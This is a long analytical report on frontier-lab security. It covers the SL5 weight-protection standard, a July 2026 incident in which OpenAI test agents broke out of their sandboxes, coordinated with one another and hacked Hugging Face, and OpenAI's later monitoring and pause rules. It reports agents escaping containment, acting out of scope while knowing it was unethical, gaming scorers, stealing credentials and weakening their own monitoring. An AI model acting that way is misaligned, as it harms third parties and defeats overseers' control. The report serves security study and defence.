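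At the other site, two people bring the drive through another mantrap. The accelerators there must pass a check of their identity and software before they receive any data they could decrypt. The lab then has to erase the drive and record the new copy, or it will leave behind the kind of forgotten duplicate RAND warned about.

If the trip takes a day, the checkpoint moves at an average of 23 megabytes a second, which is tolerable for an occasional transfer. Training one model across several sites is much harder, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. The task force speculatively suggests a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronise once a day by courier. The task force's third main open question is whether any long-distance link could be safe enough to replace the courier.

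For other traffic between sites, the standard requires two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. This does not help if both devices rely on the same mathematics and someone finds a way to break it. ynet reported that, days before the Financial Times article, the NSA had warned that discoveries by AI companies could weaken some existing encryption, though officials saw no immediate or widespread threat. A spy could copy an encrypted drive today and wait for a way to read it. A frontier model loses much of its value within a year or two, so the copy would be worth less after a long wait, but the lab should still choose encryption that it can replace quickly.

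### Where research would slow down

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, would probably suffer most. They need direct access to the weights, so they have to work through an enclave. They often decide what to try next by looking at the last result, but because only signed code can run, each new idea has to wait for testing and approval. RAND's SL3 would let them work freely in a sealed room, but the SL5 Standard has no equivalent.

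The task force tries to keep the delay small for most other experiments by moving them out of the enclave. In the wider SL5 Network, people and models can run code that has not had a full human review, as long as it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. A covered model might write only a high-level plan inside the enclave, and a less capable model outside could turn the plan into code and run it. Sending out only a plan also uses very little of the permitted bandwidth.

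Another suggested saving is to remove the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Staff outside would then lose a record that could warn them of misbehaviour, so the lab would have to do that monitoring inside. The standard doesn't discuss this drawback.

The rule on entry may cause more trouble than the rules on code. Only SenL-5 custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule would require a researcher who never touches the weights to have either the highest vetting or a custodian beside them all day. A lab could respond by making hundreds of people custodians, which would defeat the purpose of such a sensitive category. The task force will probably have to set separate entry rules for the research rooms and the enclaves if it wants labs to use the system.

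### What is missing from today's data centres

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the original five security levels, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a determined top state. Nevo thinks companies are unlikely to build such a facility without government support, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that paid for this security on its own would fall behind its competitors.

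He proposes first studying whether existing sites could be converted, then building small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, and only then building full-sized centres costing tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilots could also house models that turn out to be critical after training. This would be useful because labs often discover what a model can do only once it is trained, but it would not help if the model had already been stolen from an ordinary cluster.

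General standards for AI data centres are also at an early stage. In August 2026 NIST released a first public draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats and security gaps in facilities built for AI, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft's basic recommendations may help a lab with the lower security levels, but the SL5 Standard remains the more specific guide to stopping a state.

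Some specialists want to build the protection into the hardware that holds the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about what the field should work on. A tamper-resistant module for weights ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. Banks already keep encryption keys in devices that use a key without revealing it, and a weight module would apply the same idea to a model's weights. This is much harder to engineer, because a model takes up terabytes, far more than a key, and many chips need that data at high speed. The module would have to enclose the chips as well, or extend its protection to every connection between them.

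Neither hardware proposal was among the six that the experts rated most cost-effective. Analysing how an AI might attack the systems that host it ranked fifth, which suggests that the SL5 Task Force could add measures against misaligned models at fairly low cost. However, the ranking comes from a small, connected group. The paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and could profit from several of the recommendations. Two of those three, and one of their co-authors, also appear in the SL5 Standard's acknowledgements, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

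### Is SL5 reachable?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any defence could stop the most capable states, and for a system in daily use the doubt is reasonable. Staff, new code, training data and replacement parts all have to enter the building. A state with $1 billion and several years needs to corrupt only one of these, and the standard has no proven way to protect at least two of them, staff and training data.

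Nevo argues that the US is years from being able to keep these systems from hostile states, even if its security depended on it, so it should develop the tools before it knows whether it will need them. He does not claim that success is certain. Having the tools does not in itself slow anyone's research, and most of them would also help against weaker attackers, who are becoming stronger with AI. Brundage's case, described earlier, is narrower because it rests on the size of the weights and applies only to them.

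Both arguments support starting on the long-lead work, and Brundage's also indicates that it is most likely to succeed at protecting weights. An attacker who gets past the guards and the software still has to move terabytes through a device that lets data out very slowly. Nothing comparable protects a research idea that an employee can remember, even though the standard lists research among its assets. A lab that built all of this might fairly claim that it could plausibly stop a top state from stealing its weights, which is all that RAND's definition requires, but it would have much less reason to claim the same about its methods.

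Nobody has yet tested the claim. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme. These could show how much the controls slow researchers down, but only attackers as skilled as a state's could show whether the controls work. Nevo suggests quarterly test attacks by government hackers, using zero-days, physical break-ins and real employee logins. A lab that withstood them could still be vulnerable to methods the testers didn't know, but it would have better evidence of its security than its security chief's signature.

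The timetable may be a bigger problem than the design. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the present course, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Anthropic considers something close to this automation plausible as soon as early 2027, a year or more before the standard's target date. The first models that need SL5 protection would then be kept in buildings designed to stop weaker attackers, so a small secure site that could open early might be more useful than a complete one in 2029.

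## The Hugging Face incident: when the models under test became the intruders

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past their isolation through unknown flaws in a shared service, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack another company. About four months earlier, the SL5 Task Force had put off specific measures against misbehaving models. An OpenAI team had seen early signs of trouble almost eight weeks before the company realised what its models had done.

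### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that they ran as agents, each given a task to complete without step-by-step instructions and tools such as a command line. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need extra software, many sandboxes could reach one shared service that fetched it for them.

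OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its released models from hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with the filters on. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

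*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best outside account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, to get a passing score on impossible tasks.

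The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours. The only customer-facing data they compromised was in five datasets with solutions to hacking tests, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

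The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response, so most of the information about the security team's actions comes from OpenAI.

### Eight weeks of signals

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Training and tests continued |
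| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
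| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents | Asked the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the shared service | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |
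| 21 July | | Disclosed its models' role |

The decision on 27 June not to stop the run is the hardest to defend. The responders had worked out that agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The agents had gained administrator access to that service the day before. If OpenAI had stopped the run, it would have lost some test results but had time to discover that access. OpenAI did not explain in its report why on-call staff thought stopping was unnecessary. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially no employee reasoning.

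The response on 5 July was much stronger. Staff found an unauthorised administrator account, removed the agents' access, closed the flaws they knew about and told the service's maker. They had the rebuilt service online early on 6 July, but agents were on the internet again just under 47 hours later.

On 19 July, the first steps to stop the tests came about five and a half hours after the alert. Many companies would be content with that response time against a human intruder. During those hours, agents took over a machine beneath the test environment and read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reported.

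The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. OpenAI has not said whether thin weekend staffing played a part. But a lab that runs automated tests through the weekend needs people on duty with the authority to stop them.

### How Hugging Face found out first

Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security data, found the intrusion by connecting many weak signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the attackers' actions had failed, so the few that mattered were hard to pick out.

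The company first tried this analysis with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. It also reported the attack to law enforcement because, as far as it knew, the intruder could be a criminal.

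OpenAI made the connection almost by accident when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) reconstructed this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the account left out the signals from May, June and early July. OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

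### Who knew what

By 5 July, different people at OpenAI had most of the information needed to understand the danger. One team knew that agents in separate sandboxes were leaving each other messages and sometimes reaching the internet. On-call staff knew agents were moving through the network, and the responders knew somebody had taken over the shared service. But OpenAI says neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time.

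This affected the decision to resume testing on 7 July. If the problem was faulty software, it made sense to fix it and carry on. But if hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned about getting out, they would probably look for another flaw, and a security manager would want to know how to stop them before starting again.

The incident also did not clearly belong to one department. AI researchers normally deal with models that cheat on tests, and security staff deal with unauthorised administrator accounts, but here the cheating led to such an account. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its usual safety or security categories, and that a response may need several specialist teams.

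The amount of data also made the connection harder to see. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Adam Shostack, an expert on threat modelling, cites the Reuters report in *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* and argues that the volume of data overwhelmed judgement. He also wonders why OpenAI did not use its own models to sort through the output, as Hugging Face did with its logs.

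The Straits Times reported that the two employees who warned about poor monitoring had e-mailed top executives. The general concern had therefore already reached people who could have delayed the tests, so better communication between teams would not have solved everything.

### What changed faster than the defences

The models' abilities grew quickly. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. Other agents succeeded on 26 May, and a month after that, agents had administrator access. Agents could read what earlier ones had written, so they didn't each have to start from scratch.

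Training also contributed. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. This sometimes helped them complete a task, so the training rewarded it. Willison notes that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, while the service was still open to misuse. In July the security team could delete the messages and rebuild the service, but this did not undo what the model had learned, and agents running the research model soon set up a new board.

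A threat model based on the previous month's agents therefore already understated the risk, even though OpenAI had released nothing new. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had anticipated models that could get past its sandboxes, but the defences around the tests were still designed for weaker ones.

Familiar alerts had also changed in meaning. Network scanning is often the first step of an attack, so an alert about it would cause concern in most offices, but in a hacking test it looks like expected behavior. Tracing the alert to a known test would normally be a reason to close the case, but on 27 June it should have prompted someone to ask whether the agents were still attacking only their assigned targets.

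A similar assumption probably shaped OpenAI's reaction on 17 July. OpenAI knew by then that its agents had compromised an internal service two weeks earlier, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by a swarm of AI agents. OpenAI still approached Hugging Face as a customer that might be a victim.

The third gap was between the safeguards on released models and those on internal tests. OpenAI's products have filters against dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The agents in ExploitGym were among OpenAI's most capable at hacking, but they had none of these safeguards and so had less supervision than an ordinary customer's coding assistant. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning (chain of thought), but it mainly covered employees' use of coding agents.

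OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of the safeguards, since a filter that blocks hacking would make a hacking test useless. But it could have kept monitoring on and still measured the model's full ability, because a system that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't prevent the agent from solving its task.

### What OpenAI found when it looked back

OpenAI later concluded that if the monitoring it had deployed by late August had been running at the time, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The alert would therefore have come by 10 July.

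This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and used hindsight to improve its recognition of this kind of behaviour, and a known attack is much easier to detect than a new one. OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues say the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would raise 200 false alarms, and staff might soon start to dismiss its alerts. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

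OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. The company compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models during evaluations with its production setup, which has fuller instructions and different surrounding software. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could reduce the rate of these attempts by a factor of more than 100. In a further check, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.

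The hundredfold drop suggests that an easy change can make a big difference, though OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs. It describes the setup as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding product, in another. It also does not report whether the fuller instructions lower a model's score, which matters if the test is meant to measure the model's maximum ability.

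The figure also doesn't show how much smaller the July attack would have been. Dividing the 700 attacking agents by 100 leaves seven, which might still have been enough, because a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. But the attack grew because agents recruited one another, so with far fewer participants it might never have spread. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so these results still lack an outside test.

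### A failure of separation or a new kind of adversary?

Many security specialists think the incident was fairly ordinary. The security engineer Horatau (2026) makes the most detailed case for this view in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He points out that the agents ran in separate containers but could all write to a shared service with internet access. Many of them used the same credentials, so the service could not distinguish them. They could start the message board without exploiting a software flaw. Web browser designers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break out of a sandbox, so they add further barriers. In Horatau's view, OpenAI relied on a single boundary and created an opening in it.

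Others agree with much of this. A practitioner would recognise every move in the attack, according to an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The article recommends treating a model test like a laboratory for live malware. Researchers told TechCrunch that the techniques were old, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, blames people who failed to control the agents, and notes that the attack was slow enough that someone could have stopped it.

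OpenAI puts more emphasis on the previously unknown flaws and on the agents themselves. It calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. It argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that an attacker can focus on only a few things at once. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

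Poor separation explains why the agents could cooperate and why trouble in one service spread so far. It also made flaws in that service more useful to the agents, who would have gained much less from taking it over if it had had no route to the internet. The flaws were unknown, but RAND expects defences against zero-days from SL2 upwards, so that is a weak excuse.

It does not explain the speed of the change. In early May, the same weak design kept an agent from getting out, but by July the agents could get past a set of repairs in less than two days. Competent engineers can fix the flaws they know about and expect some time before an attacker finds new ones, and OpenAI seems to have relied on that when it resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's reading of the incident explains why this was a mistake. Sophos, another security company, accepts parts of both accounts. It says the incident proves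 AI can carry out an entire intrusion, but calls it "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

Horatau's explanation is more useful for deciding what OpenAI should have done differently, because separation was within OpenAI's control. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that basic measures such as isolation and limited access remain as vital as ever. OpenAI's own explanation is more useful for deciding how strict those measures now have to be. A lab could once leave a minor gap open for a few weeks at fairly low risk, but with thousands of agents searching in parallel, it should expect them to find the gap within days. Both sides also have an interest in their explanations, since a new and unforeseeable adversary makes OpenAI look less careless, and Sophos and ESET sell conventional defences.

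On 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator access with a key and code left behind by earlier intruders. Horatau appears to be wrong to blame the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving them there. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole the service's signing key on 13 July, a week after the clean-up. The key and code were probably still there because nobody had noticed the second intrusion.

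The security explanations barely address why the models behaved this way. The models apparently did not intend to do damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it only simulated the action. Alan Woodward, an academic quoted by Scientific American, rejects the idea that the agent was "running amok". But Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the main phase took part.

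Mowshowitz therefore objects that OpenAI treats the problem as a mostly ordinary one. Stronger isolation would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have made them any less prone to attack it. That matters most for the models a lab cannot isolate, such as those that write its code and run its experiments.

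## OpenAI's rebuilt research security and the Astra pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to repair its research systems while the models inside them kept improving. From August 2026 it set out a defence doctrine with two main ideas: a lab should slow development when its security falls behind what its models can do, and it should build its research systems as if any model in them might attack. To follow the doctrine, OpenAI had to decide which work to stop, for how long, and under what conditions to restart it.

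### From the stoppage to the restart

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It spent the time hardening its research systems, attacking them in tests and extending its monitoring. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

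In early August OpenAI was also testing Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, the top threshold in its safety framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it still held back |
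|---|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped frontier models from running with code or internet-capable tools in research clusters | Each job, until staff had checked it |
| After the incident, exact dates not given | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Training of the latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
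| 18 August | Described its new controls | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many other jobs |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical | Some smaller experimental runs |

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, two days after describing it as still on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had said it would first use smaller runs to see how its models behaved, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not publish those requirements or say how much evidence it had wanted.

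On 26 August OpenAI was still building several of the controls it described, so the run probably resumed before the whole rebuild was finished. Resuming then is defensible if the systems used for the run were ready, but only OpenAI knows whether they were.

By September the evidence about Astra was much stronger. In one expert assessment, the model broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In another, it gained full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws. It also found and used two zero-days during a test that was meant to involve only known flaws.

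### Did the pause follow OpenAI's own rule?

If a model reached Critical, OpenAI's framework called for halting further development until the company had defined sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, and would slow the rest until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this slowdown as what the framework requires.

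On a stricter reading of OpenAI's framework, all development of Astra should arguably have stopped on 6 August, because OpenAI has said that it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has defined the controls, and it listed stricter controls in the same post that announced the finding. A lab can satisfy such a rule within a day by listing controls. OpenAI also promises in the framework that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. This requirement is more demanding, though OpenAI itself decides when it has met it.

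The partial pause let OpenAI move safety and alignment work to the new systems first, whereas a complete stop would have interrupted safety research too. It also set OpenAI back less, which matters to a company whose competitors are still training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that labs and countries should start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

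### Walls that allow for a break-in

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes or that OpenAI has no reason to trust. High-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer in software. A program that takes over the virtual machine still has to find another flaw to reach the real computer. The rule also covers software that only processes a model's output, because a model could hide an attack there, as criminals do in e-mail attachments.

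A virtual machine alone is not enough to contain an agent. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Network controls then kept one agent off the internet until it bypassed them through the shared software service.

OpenAI therefore wants to prevent a single compromised job or service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It is putting network controls at the sandbox and separate controls around the cluster, and programs inside should be unable to change either. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service that has access. If a task requires web pages, these jobs get stored copies from a controlled service. Other research may fetch live pages only case by case.

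OpenAI is also reducing standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when it doesn't need it. An agent that steals such an account gets all of that access at once. If permissions expire after each task, as Anthropic's do, a stolen account gives the agent less access, but researchers have to wait for each permission.

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems and find remaining gaps. It also uses tripwires. A tripwire could be a fake password that no legitimate program would try, so any attempt to use it reveals an intruder. OpenAI runs programs that attempt forbidden actions to check that the controls block them.

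Regular testing suits a lab much better than an annual inspection, because the tools can run again whenever someone changes a cluster. But the model in training may be more capable than any finished model, so the lab's best automated tester may be weaker than the model the lab needs to contain. OpenAI could compensate by giving the tester more computing power and the full design of the system, which an ordinary agent would not have. It could also test the containment with the new model itself, but that would mean encouraging the model to break out.

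### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the available reasoning, check what the agent did with its tools and review the whole sequence of events. This saves compute because the larger investigators run only on flagged activity.

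OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Because the main rule depends on capability, it covers new models without anyone having to list them, including research models that OpenAI never plans to release. The July tests showed that such research models need to be covered.

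The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of picking up worrying activity. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot do so conclusively, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* has "required" instead of "expected", which is stronger than OpenAI's wording.)

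Suppose the system detects at 14:00 that an agent is using a login from outside its task. Staff receive the page by 14:30. At 15:00 they still can't tell whether the login was a deliberate part of the test, so they pause the run without needing to prove that the agent was attacking anything.

On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to a known test. Under the new rule, they would also have to show that the agents had stayed within the test's limits.

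The delay could still be too long, because an agent can copy a password in seconds. An hour can pass between the first detection and the pause, not counting any time before the detection. OpenAI is working on software to end tests when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown would remove the wait, but a false alarm could then interrupt a major training run before anyone had checked the alarm.

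### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute (the computing used to run the models) of the jobs it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs.

Monitoring a test that uses 10,000 chips for 30 days would require another 2,000 chips. A lab with no spare chips would have to divide the 10,000 between the test and the monitoring, so the test would get about 8,300 chips and take 36 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the extra computing would cost about $4.3 million either way.

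Monitoring adds a smaller share to the computing for a whole training run, because some of that computing goes into adjusting the model rather than running it. If half of a run's computing is inference, monitoring adds about 10 per cent to the total.

Pauses cost money too. With the same assumptions, 10,000 idle chips cost $30,000 an hour, so pausing a run for eight hours overnight costs $240,000. Experts Fortune consulted in August estimated that computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the lower figure would pay for 16 such pauses. The comparison leaves out lost research time and the harm to other companies, but it suggests that staff should be willing to pause a run even when they doubt an alarm.

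### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

A pause rule is useful only if someone on duty has the authority to apply it. OpenAI has been much clearer about stopping work than about resuming it.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Pause a job after a critical alert | The safety, security and research staff who receive the page |
| End a test when nobody answers | Software, which OpenAI was still building in August |
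| Approve restarting the job | Not public; OpenAI promised clearer rules |
| Accept the safeguards for a frontier model | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group of safety leaders and overseen by a board committee |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules. OpenAI has also been developing tools that let responders find and halt tests by the type of work, agent or task, instead of tracking down each one.

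These changes give the security manager much more authority over research. The security team can now help stop an experiment without first convincing its owner that something is wrong. It also helps set the conditions for resuming. In August, many research jobs had to stay paused until engineers moved them to systems that met the new security standard, which gave researchers a strong reason to help with the move.

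But OpenAI has not said that the security manager can keep a run stopped against the wishes of senior executives. Under RAND's SL4, by comparison, the security team can veto product decisions that would weaken security. OpenAI's rule also does not cover disagreements between the security and research teams about an alert. The safest interpretation is that the run should stop, because a disagreement means nobody has conclusively shown the alert to be false.

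It makes sense to let junior staff stop a run and to require more of whoever restarts it, because a mistaken restart can let the same agents try again, as happened in July, while a mistaken pause wastes some computing time. Ideally, the person who approves a restart would not depend on the run's results. OpenAI has not said who approved restarting the large run on 28 August.

### How quickly a safe assumption expires

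The UK government's AI Security Institute has since shown how quickly an unchanged defence can go out of date. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether a model could break in without human help. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

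| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

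The test conditions favoured the models. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had considered highly capable only months earlier, failed every time, so the test was not easy.

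A lab's own hacking tests are closer to these conditions than to public use. If a security manager had approved a research network in July because Sol could not break it, that approval would have been worthless for Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then needed 64 per cent less time than GPT-6 Astra, so an estimate of how long responders had to act would also have gone out of date between the two versions.

The median of $168 is also well below the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for an amateur, though an amateur would normally need stolen weights to use Astra without its safeguards.

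Detection may remain a better defence than the result suggests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and finding flaws, but scored 52 per cent at evading detection, against Sol's 51 per cent. The model had nobody to evade in Zero Energy, so the institute's test left out the advantage that a lab still has if it watches its network and can stop a run in time. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the two evaluations probably set different standards for a hard target.

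### The model as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a more general case for distrusting models, described in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights in the same way. He said companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

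Nadella therefore wants companies to treat every advanced model as an insider risk. He does not assume that models are malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Companies already handle powerful employees by establishing who they are, limiting their access and recording what they do. For a model, companies should keep these controls outside the model itself. Nadella also wants records of its actions that people can read and nobody can alter, audits that do not depend on the model under review, and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop it mid-task.

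Nadella's principle is good advice for a company that buys a model, and it fits much of what OpenAI has done. A lab would find it harder to follow completely, because its models write and review some of the software that controls them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine tasks and that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A lab can apply the principle more strictly by giving agents no permission to change monitoring code and requiring two people to approve each change.

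Models are easier to test than human insiders because a lab can expose the same model to a temptation hundreds of times. After the July incident, OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had designed the test around an attack it already understood and was training its models against that kind of behaviour. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found that Astra exceeded its permitted scope and that the monitoring had gaps. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks, but the finding is a good reason not to relax the outer controls after one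 perfect score.

### Can models guard other models?

OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. It argues that security will then improve along with the models. A stronger model can also be better at defence, whereas a firewall does not improve when the lab trains a new model. People also could not inspect every token that thousands of agents produce.

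The main difficulty is that a monitor may have the same faults as the agent it checks. If a lab builds both from the same model, they share much of their data and training, so when the agent wrongly treats an action as justified, the monitor may too. Nadella tries to avoid this with a rule that no model should check its own work, but two versions of a model from the same lab may be too similar for the rule to help much.

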